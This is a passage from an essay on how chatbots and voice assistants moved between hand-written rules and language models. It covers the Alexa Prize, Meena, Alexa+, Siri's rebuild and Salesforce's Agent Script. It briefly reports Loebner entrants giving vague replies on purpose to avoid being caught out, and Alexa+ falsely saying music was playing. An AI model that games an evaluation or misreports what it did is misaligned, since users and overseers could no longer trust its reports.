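The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, was a contest for the program that judges found most like a person in typed conversation. Hand-written programs dominated it. ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, won three times between 2000 and 2004. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural system with Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, which had won the prize five times by then.

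ALICE and Mitsuku both extend ELIZA's method. Wallace stored ALICE's knowledge as about 40,000 entries, which pair a pattern with a reply. An entry can also simplify a message and pass it on to another entry. For example, one entry turns "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?", so Wallace had to write the answer only once. Mitsuku uses the same format.

These wins are weak evidence for rule-based systems. The large AI labs generally did not enter, so hand-written programs mostly competed with one another. A program could also do well by giving vague replies. Adiwardana and colleagues point out that entrants in such contests often did this on purpose, because a vague reply is hard to recognise as a mistake.

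### Social chatbots on Alexa

Amazon's Alexa Prize, which held its first contest in 2017, tested chatbots with far more people. University teams built chatbots that could discuss films, sport or the news, and Amazon offered them to Alexa users in the United States. The goal was a coherent, engaging conversation of 20 minutes and a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

When a user said "let's chat", Alexa connected them to a randomly chosen bot without naming its team. The user could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked how they felt about speaking with that bot again. According to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), users started more than a million conversations during the first contest. A small panel of judges then chose the winner from the finalists.

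Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won the first final with an average score of 3.17 and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to Amazon. Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California, Davis* (2018) reports almost the same result for Gunrock, with a score of 3.1 and an average of 9 minutes 59 seconds. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) reports a much higher score for the 2020 winner, Emora, which received 3.81, against 3.17 and 3.14 for the second- and third-placed systems.

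Ordinary users talked to the bots for much less time than the judges did. *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* puts the 2020 total at about 793,000 conversations and 19,000 hours, which is less than a minute and a half per conversation.

The early winners could not simply train a network on recorded chats. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), an account of Sounding Board, explains that there were too few recorded conversations for a purely statistical design. Adiwardana and colleagues list Gunrock and Mitsuku among the chatbots that depended on complicated hand-designed frameworks.

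Many teams ran several reply generators on each message, some scripted and some neural, and used another component to select the best reply. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's review of the first contest, found that a good selection component significantly increased ratings and the number of turns. It also suggested that one bot might need retrieved, generated and mixed replies for different parts of a conversation.

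### Inside Alquist

Alquist, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, finished in the top three in each of the first four contests and won the fourth. Two members of its team described it in doctoral theses.

*Natural Language Understanding in Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Pichl, 2024) describes the first version, in which a classifier sent each message to one of several modules. Most of the conversation ran through 16 scripts on subjects such as books, sport and jokes. A neural network trained on about three million pairs of messages and replies from Reddit handled small talk and responded when no other module had a reply.

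Conversations that used the fun-facts script had the highest average rating, 3.97, followed by those with jokes, at 3.93. The news script held people's attention longest, for 102 seconds on average. The ratings are only a rough guide to the scripts, because Pichl assigned each conversation's rating to every script used in it.

Each of these scripts was a large program, so people who couldn't write code had trouble changing it, and the conversations were rigid. Marek (2023), in *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI*, describes how the team replaced them with many short scripts that designers could draw in a visual editor. In the fourth version, each script had a set of topic tags, and the program chose the next script by comparing its tags, $A$, with those of the last one, $B$:

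$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Suppose the last script had the tags "films", "action films" and "actors". A script that asks whether the user eats popcorn during action films has five tags: "food", "snacks", "popcorn", "films" and "action films". The two sets share two tags, so the overlap is 2/5. The designer can also add a condition so that the program asks this only if the user has said they like action films.

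Marek gives these results for the week of each final:

| Contest | Scripts | Average user rating | Median conversation | One in ten lasted longer than | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 3.44 | 2:06 | 8:24 | 2nd |
| Second | 164 | 3.60 | 2:13 | 12:49 | 2nd |
| Third | 164 | 3.59 | 2:06 | 12:31 | 3rd |
| Fourth | 273 | 3.51 | 1:30 | 9:11 | 1st |

The version that won had a lower user rating than the two before it and the shortest median conversation of all. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that the team had cut back its well-tested scripts that year to experiment with neural replies. But this doesn't show that the neural replies caused the weaker results. Emora's team had moved in the opposite direction, towards hand-written logic, and its new system understood less of what users said.

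Amazon also kept the previous year's winning bot running for a small share of users, and its rating was 9.7% lower than a year earlier. The average rating of the new bots fell by only 4.1%, and Alquist's fell by about 2% between the two finals. The old bot's rating fell partly because its knowledge was out of date, but Hu and colleagues think users had probably also come to expect more. The new bots may therefore have been better than their predecessors despite lower ratings.

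The same contest produced some evidence for neural replies. In its first week, ratings were 37% higher than at the same stage a year earlier, and Hu and colleagues credit a neural reply generator that Amazon had given every team. The improvement disappeared as the teams began to experiment.

The ratings were noisy. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) notes that some plainly bad conversations in the first contest got good ratings. In 2021, outside raters scored 930 conversations, and the correlation between their ratings and the users' was only 0.21. Users gave the top rating 311 times, and the outside raters gave it 27 times. Averaging thousands of ratings reduces random noise, but it doesn't show whether users or outsiders judge conversations better.

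### Meena and a measure that vague bots can't win

Google's Meena was a test of whether a chatbot needed hand-written topics. Adiwardana and colleagues trained a single network with 2.6 billion weights on 40 billion words of social media conversation, without scripts or a database of facts.

People judged whether each chatbot reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit almost any remark, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The overall score, called SSA, is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies.

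To show why they needed both questions, the researchers made GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else. People judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT. The airline's referral bot would also do well on the first question, because generic replies can be sensible.

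In the main test, people chatted about anything they liked for at least 14 turns, and other people then labelled the replies:

| | Source of replies | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 86% |
| Meena, with tuned sampling and a filter | neural network | 79% |
| Meena, network alone | neural network | 72% |
| Mitsuku | hand-written patterns | 56% |
| Cleverbot | earlier users' messages | 56% |
| DialoGPT | neural network | 48% |
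| XiaoIce | mixed | 31% |

Of Mitsuku's replies, 72% made sense but only 40% were specific. DialoGPT's low score shows that neural networks did not always outperform other kinds of systems.

The comparison with the older bots was not quite fair. Google's own volunteers chatted with Mitsuku and XiaoIce, while paid workers chatted with Meena. The volunteers used the Mitsuku on the public website, which was not the version that had competed for the Loebner Prize. XiaoIce, a Chinese companion bot, is designed to keep users coming back for months, which SSA doesn't measure. Still, Meena led Mitsuku by 23 points, and these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

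Adiwardana and colleagues also trained many versions of the network and found that the better a version predicted the next token, the higher its SSA. Prediction quality explained 93% of the variation in SSA between versions in the free conversations. This pattern mattered more for the future of chatbots than Meena's score because developers could improve a chatbot on every topic at once by training a better predictor, whereas Alquist's team had to write each new script by hand. The researchers did not know how far the pattern would continue.

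### Neural replies inside a script

Marek used the same two questions to test a hybrid in Elysai, a mobile app that talks with people about their relationships. The app follows scripts, and Marek compared ways for it to reply when a user says something the script doesn't cover. From April to August 2022, one group of users received stock phrases such as "I see". Another received replies from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. A third received replies from PraGPT, Marek's own model, which had only 117 million.

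After each reply, the app returned to its script. Five people rated 960 examples without knowing where the replies came from. They also judged whether each reply was coherent, including whether it led smoothly into the script's next line.

| | Sensible | Specific | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| PraGPT | 93% | 90% | 99% |

On the first two measures, the stock phrases did exactly as well as GenericBot. They were coherent because they added nothing that could conflict with the next line. GPT-3 sometimes asked a question just before the script asked another. It could also be rude. When a user said that their best friend was called Ovia, GPT-3 replied, "I don't think that's a great name."

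PraGPT did better partly because Marek had trained it on similar conversations and could tell it what kind of sentence to produce, such as a statement rather than a question. GPT-3 received only a written prompt. The result shows that adding a neural model to a script can make the script's weakest replies much better. It doesn't show that small models are better than large ones, and a current model would rarely make GPT-3's mistakes. Marek didn't compare the hybrid with a language model running the whole conversation, so we can't tell from the test whether the script was worth keeping.

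### Language models take over open-ended chat

By the fifth Alexa Prize, in 2023, many teams had made language models central to their bots. The winner was GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara. *GauchoChat* (2023) reports that the bot's main source of replies was a generative language model.

Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* that other teams kept some of their scripts. Alquist still had a library of them, but a language model took over for several turns when a user said something unexpected. It also took over when the user asked a question and after some scripted openings, such as a fun fact.

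Stanford's team used a language model to write some of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations in advance. The model extended a map of possible conversations to more than 2,000 points, and people could read and correct the result before any user heard it. Writing in advance also made the bot faster. Conversations that reached the most general of the new points averaged a rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for the rest. However, people who enjoy a conversation stay longer and so reach more of the map, which could explain some of the gap. Amazon announced that the team had won a new prize for scientific innovation.

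User ratings didn't rise as the models improved. The abstract of *Advancing open domain dialog* reports a best weekly average rating of 3.50 in 2023, with one in ten conversations lasting longer than 9 minutes 8 seconds. The best figures in 2021 were 3.56 and 12 minutes 7 seconds. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, so users may have expected more.

Large models were also slow for spoken conversation. Some bots said a short first sentence while the model was still working on the rest. While it was still talking, Chirpy Cardinal predicted several things the user might say next and prepared replies to each.

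Models have since become faster and much more capable, and they now dominate open-ended chat. Pichl mentions the many apps that offer a virtual friend or partner, which would once have required a team of scriptwriters. Scripts remain useful when the designer wants to steer the conversation, such as through a set of questions about a user's relationships. When the chat has no set goal, scripts mainly limit what a good model can talk about.

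### Salt in food

Tayal, Salunke and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients*, compared two voice assistants, one a hybrid and the other a language model, on a much narrower task. Both tell people with heart failure, who have to limit their salt, how much salt a food contains. Twenty African American patients tried both from their hospital beds, in random order, and asked each about the same foods.

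In the hybrid, a neural network filled slots for the food, its type, how it was cooked, the amount and the unit. If a slot stayed empty, the assistant asked about it up to twice. It then used rules to find the food in an American government database and do the arithmetic. For instance, if the database gave the salt in 100 grams and the patient asked about two pounds (907 grams), the assistant multiplied the figure by 9.07. The other assistant used GPT-4, which had access to the same data and was instructed to behave as much like the hybrid as possible.

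| | Hybrid | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an amount of salt | 84% | 62% |
| Gave the correct amount | 37% | 24% |
| Words per reply | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Average number of turns | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Got the weight of the food right | 29 of 85 times | 59 of 64 times |
| Patients who preferred it | 11 | 9 |

Neither assistant was accurate enough for patients to rely on. The researchers call the first row "task completion", but it includes wrong answers. The hybrid did well on this measure partly because it assumed 100 grams whenever it failed to identify the weight. A patient who had eaten 300 grams would then be told that the meal contained about a third of its actual salt, which is arguably worse than getting no answer.

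The scoring also favoured the hybrid. Tayal and colleagues counted an amount as correct if it matched the first database entry that fitted the description, which is also how the hybrid chose its entries. If GPT-4 picked another reasonable entry for "grilled chicken", its answer would count as wrong. The hybrid's 13-point lead in accuracy may therefore overstate its advantage.

GPT-4 was much better than the hybrid at interpreting what patients said. Patients measured food in spoonfuls, described a hot dog as the size of a mobile phone and asked about "3 inches of bacon". *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Monitoring Salt Content in Food* (2024) describes how the hybrid learned from conversations that the researchers generated from templates. Adding rules improved its accuracy by 20% in those conversations, and the researchers concluded that rules were essential. But real patients didn't speak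 like the templates, and the rules for multiplying salt content couldn't compensate when the food's weight was missing.

GPT-4 often did not follow its instructions to use fewer than 40 words and not to mention the database. Its replies averaged 54.5 words, and 38.5% of them mentioned the database. One reply included a question about the colour of a bell pepper, although colour does not affect salt content.

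The hybrid's mistakes were easier to trace than GPT-4's. The researchers counted 27 missed slots, 9 wrongly identified foods and 5 arithmetic errors, among others. They couldn't tell which data GPT-4 had used or how it had reached its answer.

These results suggest that a system would work better if GPT-4 filled the slots and rules handled the database and the arithmetic. CALM divides the work similarly. Tayal and colleagues plan to combine the strengths of the two systems but have not yet tested this.

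Eleven of the 20 patients preferred the hybrid and nine preferred GPT-4, but with so few people, the share of all such patients who prefer the hybrid could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Thirteen of the 20 chose whichever assistant they had tried first, though this could also be chance. People who liked the hybrid mentioned its short, precise answers, while those who liked GPT-4 mentioned its clear questions and fuller explanations.

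### When a hybrid has the advantage

How open the task is seems to matter most. Rules can help answer a question about salt or a refund because a program can look up or calculate the answer. When the question is about someone's favourite film, there is nothing to calculate, so rules can mainly steer the conversation. Even a narrow task needs a system that can interpret unexpected wording, because users can phrase things freely in both cases. Patients, for example, could measure bacon in inches even though the question had a numerical answer.

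A hybrid is also more valuable when errors have serious consequences, but user ratings are a poor measure of how many errors there are. Users notice some errors at once, such as GPT-3 insulting a friend's name, but a patient can't tell that a figure for salt is three times too low, and an airline passenger can't tell that a promised refund breaks the airline's policy. The heart patients split almost evenly between the two assistants, even though one gave the correct amount more often. A company that chose its bot by customer satisfaction could easily choose the one that made more false promises.

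Hybrids have less of an advantage on some tasks when the model is stronger. In the tax experiments, Prolog greatly improved GPT-4o's sums but barely helped GPT-5.1. It did help newer models when the figures in the tax code were changed, so a hybrid may still be the safer choice for rules that change often. The salt study used GPT-4 and Marek used GPT-3, so their results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

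Most of these studies also changed several things at once. The salt hybrid and its rival used different neural networks as well as different designs. Rasa's test of CALM compared GPT-4 plus flows against an older classifier plus scripts, but not against GPT-4 alone. The experiments with Hybrid Code Networks predate modern language models. To learn what the rules contribute, an airline would have to use the same current model in two bots, one with the refund rule in a program and one with it only in the instructions. It could add a fully scripted bot and send all three the same requests, repeating each request as τ-bench does.

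The test would have to be large. If the language model alone handled 96% of refund requests correctly and the hybrid 98%, the airline would need about 1,140 independent conversations with each bot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 99% and 99.5%, it would need about 4,700 with each. Even that smaller difference would be worth detecting, because at 100,000 requests a year it amounts to 500 wrong decisions.

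## What happened at Amazon, Apple and Salesforce

Companies can rarely run such a clean test on a product already in use. Amazon, Apple and Salesforce all had to connect language models to software that contained years of hand-written logic, and much else changed at the same time. Amazon rebuilt its voice assistant as Alexa+, in which language models choose among hand-written functions. Apple tried to join the old Siri to a language model, gave up and rebuilt Siri. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, replaced some of the language model's decisions with fixed steps.

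### How Alexa+ handles a request

The Alexa that Amazon launched in 2014 combined small learned models with thousands of hand-written rules, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* reports that comedy writers also filled a database with jokes, and that staff wrote Alexa's replies to marriage proposals, which more than a million people had made by 2017.

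Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa with its own large language model in September 2023 but did not release it widely. Former employees told Goldman that it had failed the company's criteria for launch. One former manager had concluded that Amazon would need to run two systems for a while, one for the old features and one for the new, but superiors said to "burn the bridge" with the old model.

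The same employees blamed the way Amazon had organised the work. Alexa had large divisions for the home, music, shopping and so on, and each wanted to train the language model on its own data. If the home team trained the model to control lights and the music team then trained it on songs, it could get worse at controlling lights, because all the training adjusts the same weights. One scientist called finding a balance for 12 divisions "almost a lottery". Amazon said the details were dated and disputed several of them.

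Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. It consists largely of what the company calls experts. Panos Panay, Amazon's devices chief, describes these as groups of systems, capabilities, APIs (sets of functions that one program offers to others) and instructions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One expert handles reminders, for example. The experts use tens of thousands of services and devices, many of which worked with the old Alexa.

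Two of the people who built Alexa+, the engineer Luu Tran and the product manager Sai Rupanagudi, explained how it works in a talk in December 2025. Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. In their example, Rupanagudi wants Alexa to tell him if nobody has fed his dog Daisy by noon. Alexa+ first has to connect "Daisy" with a golden retriever and with the camera near her food. A language model then chooses an expert, which could plausibly be the one for notifications, reminders or calendars. Next it chooses one of that expert's functions and fills in details such as the condition, the time, how often to check and whom to notify, and ordinary software carries out the request.

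Tran thought that choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because later steps can seldom make up for a wrong choice. At first his team put examples of correct choices in the model's instructions and added another whenever they found a bug. Accuracy fell as the examples became too numerous and too specific, and some contradicted each other.

Background information caused similar trouble. The model needed a list of the lamps in the house to handle requests about lights, but the same list made it worse at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon. XCON's maintainers faced the same kind of problem, but its rules were separate enough that someone could find the one at fault. Tran's team reduced the problem by removing examples and redesigning the functions to make their purpose obvious.

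The next difficulty was speed, because people will wait for a chatbot to reply but expect a light to come on at once. A model takes far longer to write a token than to read one, so the engineers stopped it from writing out its reasoning in the live product, even though writing it out can improve accuracy. They also merged small functions into larger ones, which left the model with fewer choices to make.

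Another technique was to give the same request to a small, fast model and a larger, slower one. Alexa+ starts acting on the small model's choice and discards the work if the larger model's choice is different. Because a wrong choice could unlock the front door, for example, the engineers had to restrict the technique to actions that are harmless, such as looking up which lamps are in the kitchen, or that Alexa+ can undo.

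Tran said that some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", don't need a language model, and that a smaller, purpose-built model was enough for answering questions about a document the user had emailed in. By 2026, Alexa used more than 70 models, according to Daniel Rausch, who runs it. Alexa+ is therefore a hybrid in which networks make most of the decisions, hand-written software carries them out, and guardrails check the models' inputs and outputs.

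### Lights, timers and music

Tran told the audience that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" was not acceptable. Many reviewers thought Alexa+ was roughly that reliable. According to 9to5Mac's summary of his New York Times review, Kevin Roose found the conversation more fluid but some basic commands broken, and could not yet recommend it. Tangermann reported in Futurism that Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge had found Alexa+ frustrating in her smart home. His article quotes the objection that "what you want when controlling your home is predictability".

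In *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, Del Rey (July 2025) described asking Alexa+ for music from Spotify. Alexa+ replied that Spotify was playing, but there was no music. Del Rey allowed that a wrong setting might have been to blame, but the reply was still false. A bot makes the same kind of error when it tells a passenger about a refund nobody has paid.

Other evidence was more favourable. Del Rey found Alexa+ "pretty good" overall and ordered an Uber by voice without trouble. Consumer Reports called it a much better assistant, particularly for controlling a smart home, though with occasional odd glitches. Panay told Del Rey that users could now schedule the lights to dim and the doors to lock at half past eight every night with one spoken sentence, a task that used to take at least 18 steps in the app. Rausch reported that people who moved to Alexa+ listened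 to 25% more music. This is Amazon's own figure and may leave out people who switched back, but such an increase would be surprising if music requests failed very often.

The worst figure comes from David Pogue's review *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, in which Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right. Reviewers naturally test ambitious requests and newly advertised features, so the result doesn't mean that half of all requests to turn on a light failed.

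For lights, even a much lower failure rate annoys people. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day. If Alexa+ carries out 98% of them correctly, about three fail each week. At 99.9%, one fails about every seven weeks. A reviewer who tries each command once or twice could hardly tell the two apart, but a family would notice the difference within two weeks.

Long-standing users were also a difficult audience. One former Amazon scientist told Goldman that customers had been "talking in Alexa language", having learned which phrases worked and stopped using the others. The old Alexa might have failed on most of the sentences a new user could think of and still succeeded nearly every time on the ones its owners actually said. Better understanding of unusual wording brings these owners little benefit at first, while any new mistake with "turn on the kitchen light" makes the assistant worse for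 them.

Complaints continued into late 2026. In July, Amazon extended what Alexa+ could do in a smart home and promised easier control (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa+ just got a major free update*). In November, the German technology site mobiFlip published Martin Thalberg's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), an account of turning Alexa+ off after a week. Thalberg had used Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, and he complains that Amazon spoiled exactly what used to work. He is only one user, and satisfied users rarely write articles. Amazon would have to publish failure rates for the old and new systems on the same commands to show whether Alexa+ is less reliable.

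### Apple's first architecture

Apple showed a more capable Siri in June 2024. A user could ask for a podcast that a friend had recommended, and Siri would find it in a message or an email and perhaps play it. Apple expected to deliver this by December, or by spring 2025 at the latest, but that spring it announced a delay.

That June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay to Ulanoff (2025) for *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri's architecture. The first was working when Apple made its 2024 videos, and engineers spent months improving it, but it never became good enough to release. So Apple moved to the second, which Federighi called a "deeper end-to-end architecture".

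Federighi was more specific at a staff meeting in August. The first version merged two systems, according to *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025), a Bloomberg article published in The Star. One handled Siri's existing commands, such as setting a timer, and the other was based on language models. "We initially wanted to do a hybrid architecture," he told staff, but it "wasn't going to get us to Apple quality".

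This is the clearest case of a large company trying to combine old rules with a language model and abandoning the attempt. But Federighi didn't describe a specific failure in either account, so outsiders can only infer what was likely to go wrong.

### Who answers the follow-up question

In Apple's first design, one system handed the conversation to another. This is easy when the command is complete. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes", a program can recognise the command and pass it to the old system, which then has everything it needs to set the timer.

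Incomplete commands cause trouble. If the user says only "set a timer", the old system, an intent-and-slot assistant, finds the duration slot empty and asks, "For how long?" The user's next words could go to either system, and designers have at least three ways to decide which.

| Who receives the reply | "Ten minutes" | "However long a soft-boiled egg takes" |
|---|---|---|
| The old system, until its slots are full | It sets the timer | It finds no duration and repeats the question |
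| Whichever system a router picks for each message | The router may pick the language model, which has no timer waiting | The language model explains how to boil an egg, and no timer starts |
| Always the language model, which calls the timer function | It sets the timer | It works out about six minutes and sets the timer |

If the old system keeps handling the conversation, the assistant becomes rigid just after asking a question, and the user loses the benefit of the language model. If a router chooses a system for each message instead, any message can go to the wrong one. With a router that is right 98% of the time, about one in ten five-message conversations will have at least one message sent to the wrong system, assuming that routing errors are independent.

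The two systems also need to share a memory. Someone who sets an alarm through the old system may then say, "Make that half an hour later, I've got a headache." The language model can interpret this only if it has a record of the alarm. "Cancel that" is harder, because each system may have a different record of the last action. Engineers can copy information between the systems, but they have to do it for every command, and if they miss one, the assistant will seem to have forgotten what it just did.

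In the table's last arrangement, the language model handles the whole conversation with the user, so there is only one record of it. If the duration is missing, the hand-written timer function signals this to the model, which then asks the user for it. The model can still choose the wrong function or say it has set a timer when it hasn't, as happened with Del Rey's music.

This problem arises when two systems both interpret what the user says. Hand-written rules alone do not cause it. In Rasa's CALM, for example, rules determine what to ask next, but one language model interprets every message. Federighi described the first version of the new Siri as having two systems interpreting requests, although Apple has not confirmed that follow-up questions caused it to fail.

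### Siri AI

Apple introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it with iOS 27, its new iPhone software, on 14 September, 27 months after the original demonstration. The release was still a beta, or unfinished version. Apple limited it to English at first and said it would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China (Apple, 2026).

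Siri AI processes a request in several steps, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). Speech recognition first turns the request into text. A program called the System Orchestrator then builds a prompt and selects either a model on the phone or a larger one on a server to handle it. The orchestrator can also use the App Toolbox and Spotlight, Apple's search index of the user's own material, and Siri can carry out actions inside apps. This differs from what "end-to-end" often means in machine learning, where a single network turns the raw input into the final output. Federighi seems to have meant by the phrase that one design handles every request, from timers to open questions.

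Apple's executives have given slightly different impressions of how much they replaced. In 2025 Federighi said the second architecture was not a fresh start, and that the first had been about half of it. In 2026 Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, said the abandoned version was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and that Apple had rebuilt Siri "from the ground up". Both could be true if Apple kept the half based on language models and extended it to the commands that the old system handled.

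Siri AI was received better than its delay might have suggested, though not for the strength of its models. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, thought the models were well behind those of the leading labs. He saw Siri AI's advantages as coming with the phone, having access to the owner's information, and being able to act within the owner's apps. Two of these depend on conventional software that Apple and other developers wrote.

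Pogue also tested Siri AI, with 125 requests. Christoffel (2026) reported on the test in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, and if the "100+" in the title refers to successful requests, at least 80% worked. That is higher than Alexa+'s rate of about half, but Pogue used a different list of requests and tested a different kind of device. An assistant on a phone also doesn't have to work with lamps and locks from dozens of manufacturers.

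It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new architecture, because Apple changed several other things between the version it abandoned and the one it released. It put Rockwell's team in charge, and it developed the new models jointly with Google, using Google's Gemini models. The largest model on the phone grew from 3 billion parameters to 20 billion. Perhaps the original hybrid would have worked with the 2026 models, or the end-to-end design would have failed with those of 2024. Apple could test this, but it has published no comparison.

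### Salesforce and Agent Script

Salesforce's main AI product, Agentforce, lets companies build agents that deal with customers or do office work. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to the headline, executives' trust in the models had declined.

Vivint, a home security company, had run into the sort of problem behind this advice when its agent missed instructions to send customers a survey. Sending a survey at the end of a conversation requires no judgement, and a few lines of ordinary code would do it every time. The only slightly difficult part is deciding when a conversation has ended, and a time limit would usually be enough for that.

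Salesforce objected to the report. Morgan's article for the news site Salesforce Ben, *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, repeats the report's most damaging quotation, in which the marketing executive Sanjana Parulekar said the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan that the company had not lost trust in the models but wanted more control over what agents did in real businesses. He added that Salesforce had said from the start that a language model alone was not enough.

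The disagreement is mostly about the word "trust". Thattai also said that models become less consistent as processes become more complex, and that 90% consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare. This largely supports The Information's account of what Salesforce told its customers. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had earlier put its agents' accuracy at about 93%, which would mean about 7,000 mistakes in 100,000 conversations if the figure applies to whole conversations.

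Salesforce's answer is Agent Script, which lets a developer specify the steps that must happen and leave the others to the model. Thattai's example was Adecco, a recruitment company whose agents interview job candidates. The language model handles the conversation, since candidates can describe their experience in many different ways, but the agent has to follow exactly the procedure for deciding who qualifies.

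The airline could divide its refund procedure in the same way:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Work out that "can I get out of this?" is a request for a refund | language model |
| Look up the booking | fixed step |
| Apply the 24-hour rule and the other conditions | fixed step |
| Explain the result and answer questions about it | language model |
| Send a survey | fixed step |

This helps with long procedures because small error rates compound. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all 20 in about 82% of conversations. If the developer turns 15 of them into fixed steps that always run, the model follows the remaining five in about 95% of conversations. But the developer has to write and maintain those 15 steps, and a customer whose situation doesn't fit them will be no better off than with an old-fashioned script.

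Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) calls this a "hybrid approach" and says that language models produce likely outcomes rather than guaranteed ones. It reports that more than 18,500 organisations had begun using the company's agents, which had processed over 3.2 trillion tokens. These figures measure how much people use Agentforce, not how often it gets things right. Salesforce also has a commercial reason to say that a language model is not enough. Customers can get a language model from many suppliers, but Salesforce has always sold the business records and workflows it wants to surround the model with.

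### Leaving the hybrid and returning to it

It is easy to turn these events into a neat story in which Apple left the hybrid and Salesforce returned to it. Federighi and Salesforce did both use the word. They meant different things by it, as a comparison of who does what in each system makes clear:

| System | Interprets the request | Chooses the next step | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Siri and Alexa | small learned models and rules | mostly hand-written rules | hand-written software |
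| Apple's abandoned Siri | the old system or a language model | whichever system has the request | hand-written software |
| Siri AI and Alexa+ | mostly language models | mostly language models | hand-written software |
| Agentforce with Agent Script | language model | fixed steps where the developer wrote them, otherwise the model | hand-written software |

The last column is the same throughout. Siri AI still needs a conventional program to set a timer or search a mailbox, so both learned and hand-built parts shape what it does. That makes it a hybrid by the usual broad definition. Apple abandoned the use of two systems to share the interpretation of requests. Salesforce, which never proposed that arrangement, kept the language model as the interpreter and restricted its choice of next step.

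The story is half right, since Apple did give a language model decisions that rules used to make, but Salesforce did the reverse. This is probably because their customers want different things. People ask a phone for almost anything, in any order, and can usually see at once whether a request worked, such as setting a timer. A recruitment company knows its procedure in advance and may not discover for months that an agent has been skipping a step. Three companies are too few to prove this, particularly when each describes its own product and none has published a controlled comparison.

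Their experience does suggest a way for the airline to get both the free conversation and the strict refund rule it needs. If the refund program lacks a booking reference, it should report that to the language model, which can then ask the customer for it.

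## Whether AI has really swung between rules and learning

People often see events like those at Apple and Salesforce as part of a longer history in which AI alternates between learning and rules. In the usual version, the field began with simple neural networks in the 1950s and turned to logic and rules in the 1960s. Neural networks returned in the late 1980s, statistical methods took over in the 1990s, and deep learning took over in the 2010s. In this account, the field finally settles on hybrids of learning and rules.

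Different parts of conversational systems moved from rules to learning at different times, and most of them have not moved back. A pendulum is therefore a poor description of this history, although it gets the order of events roughly right.

### What the perceptron couldn't learn

The story usually starts with the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the historian Thomas Haigh describes Rosenblatt's best-known machine, which fed signals from a 400-pixel camera through 512 weights to eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted the examples.

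In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can't learn certain simple patterns. The standard example is "one or the other but not both". Suppose the airline wants to refund a ticket automatically if the passenger paid by card or by voucher, and to send the case to staff if the passenger used both or neither. A single unit gives the card a weight $w_c$ and the voucher a weight $w_v$, adds the weights that apply, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold $t$. It would need

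$$w_c > t, \qquad w_v > t, \qquad w_c + w_v \le t, \qquad 0 \le t$$

The first two conditions make $w_c + w_v$ greater than $2t$. Since $t$ isn't negative, the sum is also greater than $t$. This contradicts the third condition, so training can't find weights that meet all the conditions.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "card or voucher", another detects "both", and the output is yes if the first is on and the second is off. But according to *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021), Minsky and Papert also argued that such networks would in general be impossible to train. They had not proved this, and it turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the error in the output to adjust the weights in every layer.

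### Counting citations

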